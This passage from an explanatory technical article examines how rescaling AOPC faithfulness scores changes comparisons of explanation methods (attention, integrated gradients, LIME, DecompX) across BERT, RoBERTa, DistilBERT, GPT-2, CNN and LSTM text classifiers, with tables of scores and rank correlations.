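Edin and colleagues applied the method to twelve publicly available classifiers. Six are sentiment models, a BERT and a RoBERTa for each of the Yelp, IMDb and SST datasets, and they tested each model on all three datasets. The AG-News models are a BERT, a RoBERTa and a DistilBERT, and the models for the SNLI sentence pairs are a BERT, a DistilBERT and GPT-2. The explanation methods included attention, integrated gradients, LIME and DecompX, which tracks each word's contribution through all the layers of a transformer.

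On Yelp reviews of at most 12 words, the upper limit was around 0.3 for the RoBERTa trained on IMDb and around 0.8 for the BERT trained on Yelp. A raw score of 0.25 would therefore be close to the best possible for the RoBERTa but poor for the BERT. The two models differ in training data as well as architecture, so the gap does not isolate the effect of architecture.

Rescaling removed much of the apparent difference between models on these short reviews. With DecompX, the six sentiment models had raw comprehensiveness scores from 0.22 to 0.61 and rescaled scores from 0.61 to 0.84. The model with the highest raw score rose only from 0.61 to 0.69, while another rose from 0.51 to 0.84, the highest rescaled score.

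For longer texts, Edin and colleagues used Kendall's tau to measure how far the rankings before and after rescaling agreed:

| Dataset | Models: comprehensiveness | Models: sufficiency | Methods: comprehensiveness | Methods: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDb | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
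| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

The ranking of methods within a model changed little, with a tau of at least 0.81 throughout. The ranking of models changed more in most cases, and most of all on AG-News. Edin and colleagues call this pattern consistent across datasets, but the SNLI models kept the same order by sufficiency, and the order of models by comprehensiveness stayed mostly the same on the three sentiment datasets. The low tau on AG-News calls for some caution because it compares only three models, so reversing one of the three pairs lowers tau from 1 to 0.33.

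Text length probably explains why rescaling had less effect on the longer reviews. Edin and colleagues suggest that models ignore most of the words in a long text, so once the important ones are masked, masking the rest leaves the drop unchanged. If models A and B received 46 extra words that neither used, their perfect scores would be 0.98 and 0.992, and the gap between them would shrink from 0.15 to about 0.01.

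It may seem odd that rescaling changes the ranking of methods at all. For a single prediction it cannot. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, point out that a positive rescaling that depends only on the model and the input leaves the order of explanations unchanged. But researchers average over many texts, and each text has its own range. In this example, the lowest possible score is 0 for both texts:

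| | Text 1 (highest possible 0.8) | Text 2 (highest possible 0.1) | Raw average | Rescaled average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method P | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| Method Q | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

Method P does better on the raw average and Q on the rescaled one, because rescaling gives both texts equal weight. This makes sense if every prediction matters equally, but it also magnifies noise in texts where hiding words barely affects the model, such as harmless comments that keep their label throughout the masking.

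Edin and colleagues list eleven earlier studies whose conclusions rely on comparing AOPC between models. Five try to make models more interpretable through training. Others propose self-explaining networks or analyse explanations in different settings, and one is the study of out-of-distribution inputs by Hase and colleagues. Edin and colleagues did not repeat any of the eleven with rescaled scores, so it is unclear which conclusions would change. They also suspect that counting the words removed before the label changes has the same flaw, since a model that relies on few words will change its label sooner. That would affect the comparison of five networks by Chrysostomou and Aletras, but the rescaling was not designed for that score.

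### A gap that rescaling does not remove

Some models still had much lower scores after rescaling. On the longer Yelp reviews, the comprehensiveness scores for the BERT and RoBERTa models trained on IMDb were:

| Method | BERT: raw | BERT: rescaled | RoBERTa: raw | RoBERTa: rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
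| LIME | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| DecompX | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.44 |

With DecompX, the best method, rescaling reduced the gap only from 0.34 to 0.31, so different ranges explain very little of it. Edin and colleagues conjecture that most explanation methods rely on simplifying assumptions, such as words contributing independently, and that this RoBERTa fits those assumptions less well than the BERT does. They say that testing this would require studying the models' internal mechanisms.

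The later work on self-repair gives the conjecture some support, because it found that correcting for interactions can greatly improve explanations. For a one-billion-parameter LLaMA model on film reviews, gradient times input had a comprehensiveness of 0.34, and the corrected method had 0.71. The correction for self-repair contributed little to this gain, since the score fell only to 0.68 without it. The score was 0.63 without the correction for layer normalisation and 0.62 without the correction for products.

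But BERT and RoBERTa have the same kinds of layers, so these interactions cannot explain why one scores so much lower. The low score is not typical of RoBERTa either. With DecompX on the same reviews, the RoBERTa models trained on Yelp and SST both had rescaled scores of at least 0.65. Training on IMDb alone cannot explain the low score, because the BERT model trained on IMDb reached 0.75. The cause could be the combination of model and data, or the particular training run, since there was only one model for each combination. Carton and colleagues found that RoBERTa's scores kept fluctuating between passes through the training data after its accuracy had settled, even when the scores were rescaled.

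The gap also depends on the measure. DecompX's rescaled sufficiency scores were between 0.01 and 0.05 on all six sentiment models, where 0 is perfect. Its top words were enough to sustain the prediction on every model, including the RoBERTa with low comprehensiveness. Any account of why explanations are less faithful for this model would have to explain why the difference appears in only one of the two measures. Researchers still have to choose between measures after rescaling. Shanklin and colleagues prove that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, and argue that researchers must justify the choice between such measures by the purpose of the explanation.

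### Where chance falls on the new scale

Rescaling gives all models the same highest and lowest possible scores, but it does not give them the same chance level. The small models are again easy to work out. On the OR and AND models, the Shapley values are identical: 0.35 for each word in the more valuable pair and 0.15 for each word in the other. The rescaled comprehensiveness of that ranking and of a random order, averaged over all orders, would be:

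| Model | Random order | Order by Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| OR | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| AND | 0.67 | 0.73 |

A score of 0.5 is better than chance on the OR model but worse than chance on the AND model. Correct Shapley values get a perfect score on the OR model but barely beat a random order on the AND model, because the best order for the AND model hides one word from each pair first, and the Shapley values rank both words of the valuable pair at the top. The pattern reverses for sufficiency, where the Shapley values get a perfect 0 on the AND model and 0.27 on the OR model, where chance is 0.33.

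Real models do not have a chance level of 0.5 either. Putting the averages from Zhou and Shah's RoBERTa into the formula gives about 0.28 for a random order and 0.92 for LIME. If the chance level was similar for the RoBERTa trained on IMDb, attention, integrated gradients and LIME were all worse than random. Edin and colleagues did not include a random order, so we cannot tell whether they were.

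The GPT-2 results show most clearly that rescaled comprehensiveness can mislead when used alone. Because GPT-2 has no mask token, Edin and colleagues replaced words with the token that marks the end of a text. On SNLI, LIME's rescaled comprehensiveness was 0.62 for GPT-2 and 0.65 for another of the three models. When they hid the words in the opposite order, the score was still 0.61 for GPT-2 but only 0.30 for the other model. LIME's ranking therefore made almost no difference on GPT-2. Edin and colleagues suspect that an end-of-text token in the middle of a sentence disrupts the prediction whichever word it replaces.

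A random baseline is easy to add and requires no search. *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that process documents using several kinds of input, computes AOPC with features ordered from most to least important, from least to most important, and randomly in several different orders. Comparing these scores shows how far an attribution is from chance on each model, but not how much better it could have been.

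### From transformers to CNNs and LSTMs

No published study appears to have searched for these limits on a CNN or an LSTM. The case for rescaling their scores rests on the argument from the small models, which applies to any network that combines words. The earlier max-pooling example confirms this for a CNN. It compared a model that keeps the larger of two words' activations (3 and 2.8) with one that adds them. If each drop is measured as a share of the model's original output, AOPC over these two words must lie between 0.50 and 0.53 for the maximum, and between 0.74 and 0.76 for the sum. The ranges do not overlap, although both models use the same filter and the same words.

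A similar effect could explain why Siwek and colleagues found a higher AOPC on their CNN than on their LSTM. If the CNN's evidence is concentrated in a few phrases, as they suggest, the CNN resembles model B and the LSTM resembles model A. The gap might then exist even if both sets of explanations were equally good. The search would be a simple way to check this, because it needs only the models' outputs and small networks run quickly. On the film reviews in the benchmark by Atanasova and colleagues, limits found by the search could replace the rough corrections that gave different winners.

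The search does not solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs and may make it worse. It tries thousands of masked texts and keeps the most extreme results, so if a model reacts erratically to missing words, its limits will reflect those reactions. Zhou and Shah's reassuring result comes from a single RoBERTa model. An LSTM or CNN that has never seen a mask token might behave more like GPT-2 with its end-of-text tokens.

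Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, still consider this a major weakness of tests that mask inputs without adapting the model. They keep the features with the highest scores, hide the rest, and fine-tune only the model's final layer on the result. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes, this is about 100 times faster than full retraining. The rest of the network is unchanged, so the test remains closer to the model that the attribution is meant to explain. But it measures the adapted model's accuracy, which also depends on how well each architecture handles partial texts, so these scores would need a baseline for each model too.
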